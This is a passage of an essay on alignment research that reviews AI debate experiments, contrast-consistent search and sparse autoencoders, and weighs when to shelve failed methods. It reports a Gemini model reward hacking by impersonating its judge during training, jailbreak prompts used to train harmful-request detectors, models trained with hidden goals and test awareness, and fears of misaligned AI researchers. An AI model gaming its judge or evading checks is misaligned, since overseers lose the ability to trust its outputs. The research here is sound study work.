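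Two of the pairings come close to a fair test of size. On the same programming problems, a Qwen debater with 122 billion parameters and a judge with 35 billion gained at least 7 points, while a 35-billion debater and a 4-billion judge gained nothing. But size alone can't explain the results, because OpenAI's gpt-oss also gained nothing with a 120-billion debater and a 20-billion judge.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. The gpt-oss pairing met neither condition. When its judge reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of cases. With a critic, that fell to 16–31%, because the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers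 say, and the successful pairings were also the most capable overall. Still, these two conditions are more useful than a claim that debate will work on larger models, because a team can measure both before it runs a debate.

A single critique helped as much as a full debate with rebuttals, so the simpler method is now the baseline that debate has to beat. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which the experiment didn't test.

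The 2018 proposal was to train models through debate, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) finally tried this with a fairly capable model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its answers included comments that impersonated the judge. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the true answers, which wouldn't be available for the problems debate is meant for, gave 77.3%.

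This experiment could easily have produced another negative result. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the answer was right. Limiting objections to 150 words solved the problem. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction like this, debate training will probably teach current models to exploit the judge. Using a larger model instead of the word limit would not have solved the problem, and the larger model might well have been better at exploiting the judge.

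Human judges have also gained from debate when nothing was hidden from them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology. People were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, while consultancy made no significant difference. There were only two answers to choose from, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and debate took people from somewhat below that to somewhat above it. About half of them had started with a false belief about the topic. AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 went from about 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4 went from about 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

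| Study | Debaters | Judges | Text hidden from judges? | With debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | People | People | No, but limited time | 72% | 75% with text and quotations |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Yes | 84% | 74% with a consultant |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Yes | 78% | 80% with a consultant |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | Yes | 88% | 78% with a consultant |
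| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI | Yes | 76% | 54% with a consultant |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | People | No | 58% | 41% before the debate |

The accuracies in the table don't form a trend, because the questions, judges and comparisons all differ. Debate went from failure to success between 2022 and 2023 because the set-up changed, so larger models are mostly not why it started to work. Better models seem to have helped since then, but only when the judge was weaker than the critic and able to use what the critic said.

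Scale could eventually make debate worse, because human judges don't improve along with the debaters. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI models were more persuasive than people, but that arguing for the truth helped them less than it helped people. The paper suggests that the advantage of arguing for the truth may shrink as AI becomes more persuasive. Khan and colleagues found the opposite in debates, perhaps because an opponent could object. Elasky and colleagues also cite 2025 work on four kinds of oversight. Debate did best, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

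Evidence that debate training reduces this kind of cheating came four years after the first negative result, and so far it is limited to mathematics. Four years is longer than the median time left in the worked example.

### When size is not the problem

Contrast-consistent search is a method that a larger model probably can't rescue. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* as a way to find out what a model believes without telling it any right answers. They took a question, wrote one version answered "yes" and one answered "no", and trained a probe on the model's internal activity for both. The probe gives each version a probability of being true, p₊ for "yes" and p₋ for "no". Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

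(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The left-hand part penalises probabilities for a statement and its negation that don't add up to 1, since exactly one of the two is true. The other part stops the probe from answering 50% every time. The hope was that truth would be the property inside the model that best fits this pattern.

But many properties besides truth also fit this loss perfectly. Both parts of the loss are zero whenever the probe gives one answer a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0, whichever answer is "yes". The probe can therefore divide the questions into two groups in any way, answer "yes" to one group and "no" to the other, and get a perfect score. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* and showed that it also happens in practice. When they added irrelevant words to the questions at random, the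 probe could learn which word was there instead of which answer was true. When the text mentioned a character's opinion, the probe could learn the opinion.

A larger model might represent truth more clearly, but it would probably represent the character's opinion more clearly too, and the formula doesn't favour either. The method's scores might even rise on larger models if truth happened to stand out in the test questions, which would make it look as though scale had helped when the flaw was still there.

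A method can fail a fair test for at least three reasons. The model may not be capable enough, as when GPT-4 kept repeating its quotations. The team may lack resources, such as compute, training examples or time for tuning. Or the principle behind the method may be wrong, as with contrast-consistent search. Scale can make a model more capable, and a project at frontier scale usually has more resources, but neither fixes a wrong principle. Proponents who promise that scale will help should therefore be able to say what the small model couldn't do or which resources the team lacked.

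Researchers can sometimes check whether a larger model is likely to help before it exists. Michael and colleagues used skilled people as a stand-in for future AI debaters. Debate worked with people but not with GPT-4, which gave them some reason to attribute the failure to GPT-4's ability. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained their critic on the true answers to separate problems with recognising wrong solutions from problems with convincing the judge. The critic learned to recognise wrong solutions well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth, so a more knowledgeable critic might not have helped much.

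Nobody could build a similar stand-in for contrast-consistent search, but a few lines of algebra were enough to show that the method didn't single out truth.

### Why the remembered cases mislead

A method can improve with scale and still be useless, because the baseline improves as well. The AI judges that Carro and colleagues used were already right about 85% of the time in the settings above, so debate could add little. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the most capable judge did best working alone on text-only tasks where nothing was hidden from it. It is more useful to compare a failed method's score on a large model with the simplest method's score on the same model than with the failed method's old score on a small one, which is the comparison its proponents often make.

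The famous reversals are also a selected sample. Suppose 100 methods fail on small models and 10 of them would work on large ones. Researchers keep working on the 20 that look most promising, which include six of the 10. A few years later, those six are well-known examples of persistence, while the 14 that never recovered get little attention and the 80 that were dropped get none. Someone who judges by the well-known examples will think that persistence usually works, although it worked for six of the 20 methods that researchers kept, and only 10 of the original 100 could ever have worked.

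Researchers also make the opposite error in this example. Four of the 80 methods they dropped would have worked on a large model, but nobody will find out because nobody tries them on one. Disappointing papers and spent budgets show when researchers kept a method too long, but there is usually no evidence that they dropped one too soon unless someone revives it by chance. An organisation that reviews its own record will therefore see many methods it kept too long and hardly any it dropped too soon, and it may become too quick to drop them.

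An organisation that drops methods after they fail on small models could check for mistakes by picking a few dropped methods at random each year and running them on the best model available. If one in 20 now works, the organisation has an estimate of how often it is wrong to drop a method. These tests would be fairly cheap for methods that only need a model's written answers. I don't know of any organisation that runs them.

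### What is lost when a method is dropped

The history of debate shows that published material clearly helps researchers revive a failed method. Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024 reused the reading questions that Parrish and colleagues had used in 2022. Elasky and colleagues developed the software for their experiments from another researcher's code for an earlier debate project. Michael and colleagues also published a list of the differences between their set-up and the one that had failed, which someone reopening a method would want to read.

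Much of the continuity between these papers came from researchers who kept working on the subject. Samuel Bowman co-wrote both negative papers in 2022 and the positive ones in 2023 and 2024. Ethan Perez worked on the first negative paper and the 2024 one. At Google DeepMind, Zachary Kenton, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Noah Siegel and Rohin Shah worked on both the mixed results of 2024 and the training experiment of 2026. If they had all moved to other subjects after the first failures, the papers would still have been available, but it might have taken much longer for anyone to follow up on them.

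Know-how takes time to rebuild. Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year to get from their pilots to their final results because of the design, engineering and logistics. Khan and colleagues spent five weeks refining their procedure with human judges before the final test. Papers report some of what such teams learn, like the need for word limits, but tend to leave out the dozens of things the team tried and forgot about.

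Some tools never become public. Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment used the company's own training algorithm and collection of mathematics problems. If the company dropped debate, outsiders could read how the experiment went but couldn't simply continue it. Such a method is shelved rather than abandoned only if someone inside the company keeps the system working.

### How to test a promise of scale

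The trend over three sizes of coding assistant, suggested earlier for the tampering tool, is better judged by how many tampered jobs each method misses than by the gap in how many it flags. Suppose the tool flags 60, 70 and 78 of the 100 tampered jobs as the assistants get larger, and the linear probe flags 80, 84 and 87. The gap shrinks from 20 jobs to nine, but this is weaker support for the tool than it seems, because neither method can flag more than 100 and the gap would tend to shrink anyway. The tool misses twice as many jobs as the probe on the smallest assistant and 1.7 times as many on the largest, so it is catching up slowly and might need several more sizes to overtake the probe.

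Pass/fail measures can hide gradual progress. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparently sudden jumps in ability result from how researchers score the model. Suppose a job counts as a success only if a tool correctly identifies all 10 lines that an assistant changed. If the tool is right about each line 70% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will succeed on about 3% of jobs (0.7¹⁰).

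| Lines identified correctly | Jobs with all 10 lines correct |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A team that counted only complete successes would see almost none on its two smallest models and then a sudden jump, while a team that counted correct lines would see steady improvement from the start. Counting lines also makes it harder to defend a method that isn't improving. If the share of correct lines stays at 70% on every model, the method's proponents can't easily claim that a jump is coming soon. They could still be right, since a smoother measure doesn't rule out a real threshold, but they would need a specific reason to expect one.

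People who propose a continuous measure should choose it before they see the results, because if they can pick from enough measures afterward, at least one will show improvement.

Eventually somebody has to try the method at frontier scale. One trial can be enough to settle a specific claim about what the method will do, if the team has already named the model, the baseline and the score that would count as success. The team should first fix ordinary faults on smaller models. If Kenton and colleagues had gone straight to a single expensive run without word limits, they might have concluded that debate training doesn't work.

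Who can test a method on a leading model depends on the access the method needs. An untrained debate needs only the model's written answers, which anyone with a research budget can buy. Elasky and colleagues, a small outside group, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Carro and colleagues, most of them at universities and institutes in Argentina, used Claude Opus 4.5. Methods that read a model's internal activity or change its training need access that AI companies rarely give to outsiders. Even Google DeepMind ran its debate training on a Flash-class model, which is smaller and cheaper than the company's largest.

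Companies could help without releasing their models by running an outside team's code on a frontier model a few times a year and returning only the scores. The team would have to trust the company to run the test properly, and the company would have to spare some compute and an engineer's time. That seems reasonable for methods that have worked better as model size increased in tests on smaller models.

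When timelines are short, a method that starts to work only on the model developers most need to align may pass its first test just before they need to use it, or just after. Proponents who promise success at frontier scale should say how much time they would need between a successful trial and use. If the method changes how developers train the model, success on the finished model could come too late to help align that model.

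### A small bet with a weak test

The worked example shows how much a poor test matters. As before, the variant has a 10% chance of working, one researcher spends a year testing it, and m is three years. The only change is that the researcher has to use a small model, on which 30% of working variants pass the test instead of 80%. Of the variants that don't work, 10% still pass.

Of 100 such variants, 10 would work, and three of those would pass. Nine of the other 90 would also pass. A pass therefore raises the chance that the variant works to three in 12, or 25%, compared with 47% for the better test. The variant is then worth 25 × 2^(−3/3), or 12.5 units, and switching to it gains 6.8 units over the alternative. The chance of a pass is 12%, and the chance that the deadline hasn't arrived by then is 79%, so the bet is worth 6.8 × 0.12 × 0.79, or about 0.65 units. Subtracting the 0.19 units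 of other work that the researcher gives up leaves about 0.5, compared with 2.2 for the better test.

| | Better test | Small-model test |
|---|---|---|
| Working variants that pass | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of working after a pass | 47% | 25% |
| Chance of working after a failure | 2.4% | 8% |
| Net worth of the bet | 2.2 units | 0.5 units |

The bet is still worth making, but only just, and an organisation that drops every variant that fails will drop 70% of the ones that would have worked. It has little reason to drop them, because a failure lowers a variant's chance of success only from 10% to 8%, which is well above the 2% or so that justified a one-researcher test in the previous section. The organisation should still want to test the variant, but on a better model.

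The loss of about 1.8 units is also a rough estimate of what access to a large model is worth to this team. A year of one researcher's time is worth 0.19 units here, so access is worth about nine researcher-years. If a company offered the team either several more hires or a test of the variant on its best model, the team should probably choose the test.

If the team can't get access now, waiting for a suitable model may be better than running the weak test. Delaying the better test by a year multiplies its value by 0.79, leaving about 1.8 units, far more than the weak test's 0.5. At m = 1, the weak test isn't worth running, while the better test would still be marginally worth running a year later. The researcher can do other work in the meantime, as long as somebody keeps the code and notices when the model becomes available.

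## Sparse autoencoders after the negative results

Researchers could work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without waiting for access to a large model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that people had scaled SAEs up to frontier models without anything breaking. Their usefulness was less clear. In 2024 and 2025, several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, and the SAEs mostly did worse.

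### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each step, a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers. Researchers would like to interpret each number separately, but a single number often responds to several unrelated topics. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents far more concepts than there are numbers in the list. Each concept would then be a direction, meaning a particular combination of many numbers, and the directions would overlap.

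An SAE tries to separate the concepts again. If x is the model's activity, the SAE computes

z = σ(xW₁ + b₁)

x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

Here z is a much longer list than x, with one entry for each feature. The function σ sets an entry to zero unless it passes a threshold, and x̂ is the SAE's attempt to rebuild x from the features that remain. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make this quantity small:

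‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The left-hand part measures how far the copy is from the original. ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ determines how heavily training penalises each one. The SAEs in the tests below had from about 16,000 to a million features, and in some cases only about 10 were active at once.

Suppose a model's activity consists of two numbers, and an SAE has three features for baseball, French and law. Each unit of baseball adds (1, 0) to the SAE's copy of the activity, each unit of French adds (0, 1), and each unit of law adds (0.6, 0.8). If the activity is (3, 4), the SAE can rebuild it exactly from 3 units of baseball and 4 of French, or from 5 units of law. The penalty favours law because it takes one feature instead of two. But if the text was a French report of a baseball game, the SAE's description is wrong even though its copy is perfect.

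Training a sparse autoencoder produces features without labels, so researchers usually have a language model read passages that activate a feature and write a label for it. They can also set the feature to a chosen value while the model being studied is running and see how its answers change.

The most ambitious hope was that the features would be the model's own concepts, clearly separated and with none missing. Some people saw this as a step towards "enumerative safety", which meant listing everything a model represents and checking the list for danger. A more modest hope was that SAEs would reveal things nobody had thought to look for. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the features against, so researchers mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed the model's activity from a few features.

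### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an attempt to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They predicted that a detector using a few interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar prompts because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get past a model's refusals, such as asking it to play a "cocky genius". Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. For the main test, they used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and ways of making harmless prompts look harmful that were not in the training data.

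A linear probe on the model's full activity detected harmful prompts almost perfectly. Its AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single SAE feature were much worse and couldn't even fit the training examples. Probes that used about 20 features fitted those examples and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

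The original SAEs had learned from ordinary text rather than the model's conversations, so the team trained them further on chat data, which closed about half the gap. Retraining them from scratch on chat data worked about as well, and adding the probe's own training prompts made no significant difference.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so that every feature could contribute. On unfamiliar prompts, these probes scored 0.048 below the probe on the original activations, or 0.039 below it after the chat training. A probe that scores 0.95 misranks about 50 in every 1,000 pairs of prompts, while the probe on the original activations misranks about one. The SAE had therefore lost some relevant information, and choosing better features couldn't have recovered it.

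The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs in one respect. While preparing the data, the team noticed that one of the best SAE features for separating the harmless examples from the others seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected this and other giveaways before the final test, which also helped the linear probe, since it might otherwise have relied on them.

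It is still unclear why the SAEs did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. Or these SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly, or missed some of them. Accidental patterns may also have features as clear as the real signal's, in which case using only a few features wouldn't filter them out. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true. Better training might fix badly learned concepts, but it wouldn't make harmful intent any simpler.

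### Similar results on other tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader version of the same comparison on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines and spotting text written by ChatGPT. They also tried conditions where they expected SAEs to help, such as very few training examples or many wrong labels. SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of the datasets.

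They first tried to improve this by combining each feature's activity across the whole prompt instead of reading only the end, which raised the share to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they gave the baseline a comparable improvement, so improving only their own method would have given a much better result.

In one failure, a sparse autoencoder feature for the phrase "living room" identified English sentences containing it with an AUROC of 0.99, but the score fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. The feature had a sensible label, but it responded to the English phrase more than to its meaning.

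*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods could detect a concept in text and make a model write about it. One of its simplest baselines, difference in means, subtracts the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average activity on texts with it. An AI judge rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is an average that falls sharply if any of the three ratings is low.

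| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Linear probes were better than SAEs at detection but worse at steering, so the best baseline depends on the task. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples made detection much better but didn't help steering at all. The improvement in detection suggests that many of the automatic labels were poor, and Wu and colleagues acknowledged that these labels partly explained the SAEs' low scores.

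Their figures also allow a small test of the claim that SAEs will do better on larger models. From the 2-billion-parameter model to the 9-billion-parameter one, the average steering score for SAEs stayed at about 0.16 or 0.17, while the score for prompting rose from 0.71 to 1.07, widening its lead. The SAE detection score fell from 0.75 to 0.65. Two small models can't establish a trend, and the researchers read them at different layers.

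Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make two small Gemma models forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. They tested only questions that a model had answered correctly with the options in all 24 orders, so that lucky guesses wouldn't count as knowledge. Setting the relevant features to zero had no effect. Setting them to negative values removed some of the knowledge, but it damaged answers to unrelated questions more than an existing method that retrains part of the model did. On ordinary web text, the SAE method appeared to do less damage. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAE training or the way they had intervened would need a large change.

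### Whether a promising method should already be useful

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with a problem as hard as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. The team would have been encouraged even if an SAE had only come close to a good baseline, as long as it worked in a clearly different way.

They knew that one failure proves little, since the task might not have suited the method. The results were disheartening but would not have changed their direction without the failures elsewhere in probing, steering and unlearning. Some uses of SAEs had succeeded, but most of those with a clear baseline involved narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). They thought that if SAEs were a big advance, good uses for them shouldn't be so hard to find.

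Some methods do need a more capable model to work, as debate between AI systems did to some extent, but that doesn't explain the SAE's failure on the harmful-request test. The linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly, so Gemma 2 9B already contained that information, and the SAE failed to isolate it.

In the comments, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the team had chosen the wrong task. He thought that even an SAE that separated a model's concepts perfectly might not produce detectors that work better on unfamiliar data. The experiment tested whether detectors generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. If they don't, that is a limitation of interpretability in general, and he saw little reason to expect interpretability to help in this setting. He was disappointed by researchers' judgement in choosing applications.

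Another commenter argued that if people have already defined a concept and collected clean examples of it, a linear probe is more or less the ideal tool, and an SAE can only lose information. The model's representation of harm might also differ slightly from the definition used in the test. An SAE that found the model's version would do worse on the test but might better predict what the model will do.

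Marks thought interpretability was more likely to help where people can't collect data that isolates what they care about. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies, relying partly on gender. They looked through its features and removed the ones related to gender, without needing data in which gender and profession were uncorrelated. But somebody later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought and became less confident that the method would work on harder ones.

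Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied that this test wasn't the only reason the team had changed its mind. He thought SAEs had to be useful for tasks people care about, and detecting harmful intent was one of them. He would have been happy with a slightly worse score than the probe's, but he took such a large gap as a sign that the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts.

Marks's objection seems right about what the harmful-request test can show. It doesn't explain the poor results on steering and unlearning, but a broader version might. In all four studies, the researchers chose a concept in advance and then looked for it, so none directly tested whether SAEs can find things nobody was looking for. That was the more modest of the original hopes, and these studies don't rule it out.

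### What Google DeepMind decided

The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment" and moved to other work, such as studying models that researchers had trained to deceive. It kept SAEs as a tool, and said it wasn't committing to giving up on them and didn't think everyone else should stop, though it suspected that the field had invested too much in them. In March it mainly cited the negative results as its reasons, but its December post also discussed short timelines.

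The team said it could imagine returning to sparse autoencoders if it found a particularly important and tractable research direction, or if somebody made significant progress on the core problems. These conditions are sensible but vague. The team didn't say how much progress would be significant, or when it would check. It already had a suitable test, so it could have said, for example, that it would reconsider if a 20-feature probe came within 0.01 of the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts.

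The team also advised people who continued working on SAEs to spend less time improving the trade-off between reconstructing activations accurately and using few features, and more time finding out what limited SAEs on practical tasks. It admitted that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to distinguish from fixable ones.

In the terms used earlier, this was closer to shelving than abandonment, and the team left unusually extensive resources for anyone who disagreed with the decision. It had already released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, which Kantamneni and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both used for their negative results.

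### What happened where work continued

In March 2025, the most promising new design was the Matryoshka SAE. It addresses feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive when a narrower one covers the case. For example, a dog feature might be inactive on the word "poodle" because a poodle feature already accounts for the model's activity and the sparsity penalty discourages using both. Matryoshka SAEs require smaller groups of features to reconstruct the activity on their own, which forces general features to stay general. Smith and colleagues thought this fairly small change had made substantial progress.

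But progress on a known flaw doesn't necessarily make a method more useful. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs, from the original in October 2023 to the Matryoshka version in December 2024, on their own detection tasks. Newer designs did slightly better, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This is fairly direct evidence against the promise that the next variant will fix the problem, although the comparison covered only detection on a model with 2 billion parameters.

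Results for steering have been more encouraging. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that poor labels had made SAEs look worse than they were. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions by topic, and looked for features that were active on posts with a particular tag. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and used the tags as labels. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as the figure Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA, a way to retrain a model with relatively little compute, but still below simply prompting the model.

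This is a good repair, since Wu and colleagues had named poor labels as a likely cause and scores rose after the labels improved. But the comparison favors SAEs in two ways. First, asking the model also worked better with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler, and LoRA might have improved too if Jørgensen and Hansen had rerun it on the same topics. Second, they started from the features that best matched a tag. Their result shows that some features steer well, but someone who wants to control deception has to start from deception and hope that the SAE has a good feature for it. When Wu and colleagues started from the concept and used labelled examples to choose a feature, steering didn't improve.

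Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend the method for products. They describe it as controlled damage to the model and think it is mainly useful in research, where changing a feature and watching the result is a good way to check the feature's label. For most of the forums, the experiment took less than a day on one powerful machine. Gemma Scope allowed two researchers at a Danish university to reopen the question without training any SAEs.

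Work on unlearning also continued. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) claimed success in its title the same month that Google DeepMind lowered the priority of sparse autoencoder research. Researchers were still publishing new versions of the idea in September 2026, including *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026). But continued publication is only weak evidence that the method works, because people also publish new variants of methods that never become useful.

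In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, SAEs did no better than a simple steering vector at suppressing the model's awareness of tests. People had hoped that SAEs would find better and cleaner directions for this kind of work. The audit also doesn't prove that the simple vector was ideal. Google DeepMind's team points out that in such experiments it is hard to verify that a behaviour comes from awareness of the test rather than from a side effect of the steering.

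SAEs have done better at discovery. The team credits them with helping to reveal that models sometimes plan ahead, and with extracting a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model as an exercise. But Marks, who worked on that exercise, said that a baseline method, searching the training data by meaning, was also effective. That search requires the training data but not access to the model's internal activity.

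Some newer methods grew out of SAEs, such as cross-layer transcoders, which learn to imitate the computation between a model's layers so that researchers can trace how one feature leads to another. One member of the Google DeepMind team particularly liked this work because its developers accepted that the features might not be the model's true concepts and that people would have to correct some results by hand. Arthur Conmy, another member, found it exciting but saw "a lot of ifs" before it would be directly useful for safety. The team's post had already predicted that neither SAEs nor the methods based on them were likely to transform the field soon.

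### What the wait cost

About 17 months passed between the original SAE design of October 2023 and Google DeepMind's decision. Researchers spent much of that time improving the design and getting SAEs to copy model activations more accurately. The test that helped change the team's mind used fewer than 9,000 prompts and a 9-billion-parameter model. It didn't require a new frontier model or a theoretical breakthrough, so someone could probably have run a rougher version months earlier.

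The main avoidable loss therefore came from the delay in comparing SAEs with a simple baseline. Researchers can reasonably spend a year on an uncertain method if they learn during that year whether to continue. The year is worth much less if their measure of progress, such as reconstruction error, can keep improving while the method remains useless.

Repairs were also slow. Jørgensen and Hansen's partial answer to Wu and colleagues' negative result came 16 months later. With a median time left of three years, there is about a 27% chance that the deadline arrives within 16 months. This repair needed only better labels for existing SAEs, and it left the method behind prompting. Somebody also has to train new SAEs for each new model before an audit can use them, which is a serious disadvantage when companies release models quickly.

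It is harder to estimate what the people working on SAEs would have achieved on other projects. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well linear probes worked, and expected that probes could monitor frontier models for unsafe behaviour with little compute. If some SAE researchers had tried probes on such tasks a year earlier, developers might have had better monitors sooner. But nobody knows how many would have done that rather than something less useful. Some of the SAE work also had lasting value, including Gemma Scope and the practical tests.

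### Whether it was a mistake to leave

The later results don't clearly show that Google DeepMind made a mistake. SAEs improved at steering, but not enough to beat prompting, and Kantamneni and colleagues found no reliable gain from newer designs. The team had already recognised the uses that held up best, discovery and finding faults in datasets, when it kept SAEs in its toolkit.

These results don't prove that the decision was right either. When a leading team leaves a subject, progress may slow because it left, which then seems to confirm its judgement. If the team had stayed, it might have solved the labelling problem in three months instead of 16, or spent another year on variants that made no difference. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and most of the people who judge the new direction to be better are the people who chose it.

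Others kept working on SAEs after the negative results, which is slight evidence that SAEs were not one easy step from a major success. The tools were free and many people knew how to use them, so somebody would probably have found that step by now. This is weaker evidence against repairs that need a frontier model or a lot of compute, because most of the people who continued in public had neither.

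The hidden-goal exercise could properly test whether SAEs add anything to simpler tools. An AI company could train different hidden goals into several copies of a model and ask teams of similar skill to find them. Half the teams would have SAEs and every simpler tool, and the other half would have only the simpler tools. If the teams with SAEs found more of the goals, or found them sooner, SAEs would deserve more of the field's time than they now get. If those teams did no better on a frontier model, even with good labels, training new SAEs for the next model would be much harder to justify.

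## Leaving an unfinished method to AI researchers

Google DeepMind's team left its sparse autoencoders available for other researchers to work on. Some of those researchers may soon be AI systems. A team with no time to repair its failed method could then set it aside and let AI finish it.

Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, made a general version of this argument. He accepted that some research would take people decades and that powerful AI may be only a few years away, but he argued that AI systems might continue the research. Somebody will have to tell them what to work on, and even a hopelessly incomplete line of research can go into their instructions. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what is worth pursuing. He therefore wanted researchers to make as much partial progress as they could in the years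 or months left, even if they were sure that timelines were short.

His main examples were agent foundations and decision theory, and he didn't discuss methods that had failed a test. For a failed method, the argument works only if capable AI researchers arrive before the deadline, people can trust or check their work, somebody assigns them to this method, and the earlier human work improves the result.

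### Whether AI researchers would arrive in time

If the main danger is a misaligned AI researcher, as Lifland and colleagues fear, an alignment method has to work before AI researchers arrive and can't be left for them to finish. Haiku, a commenter on Vladimir_Nesov's post, objected that the AI people want as an assistant is itself misaligned and untrustworthy. Another commenter, Kabir Kumar, thought the plan wrongly assumed that AI able to do this research would have little tendency to act on its own. Someone replied that current systems fit that assumption. That reply was stronger in April 2025 than it is now, because researchers have since left AI agents to work alone for days.

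The plan needs a period in which AI can do useful research but is not yet too dangerous to use. The commenter Davidmanheim thought superintelligence could still be a long way off even if a first, limited form of AGI came soon, which would make that period fairly long. Experiments from 2026 suggest the period may have begun for some kinds of work.

### What AI researchers achieved in 2026

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one. They scored each method on a scale where 0 means that the stronger model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 means that it reaches its full ability. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days on four of the most promising known methods and reached 0.23. A group of Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours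 of combined work, for about $18,000. But the stronger model had only 4 billion parameters. Proponents of failed methods usually hope that their methods will start working on more capable models, whereas The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the agents' gains vanished on a production model.

A later experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered more kinds of misbehaviour, ten in all, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier work, propose a way to train a small model, run the training for about half an hour and receive a score from a separate program. The score combined three to five benchmarks,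 and a method got zero unless it improved every one.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. For each failure, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements remained when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

They also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, allowing up to eight hours for each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people had worked on, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. But this is weak evidence about who is better at research, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

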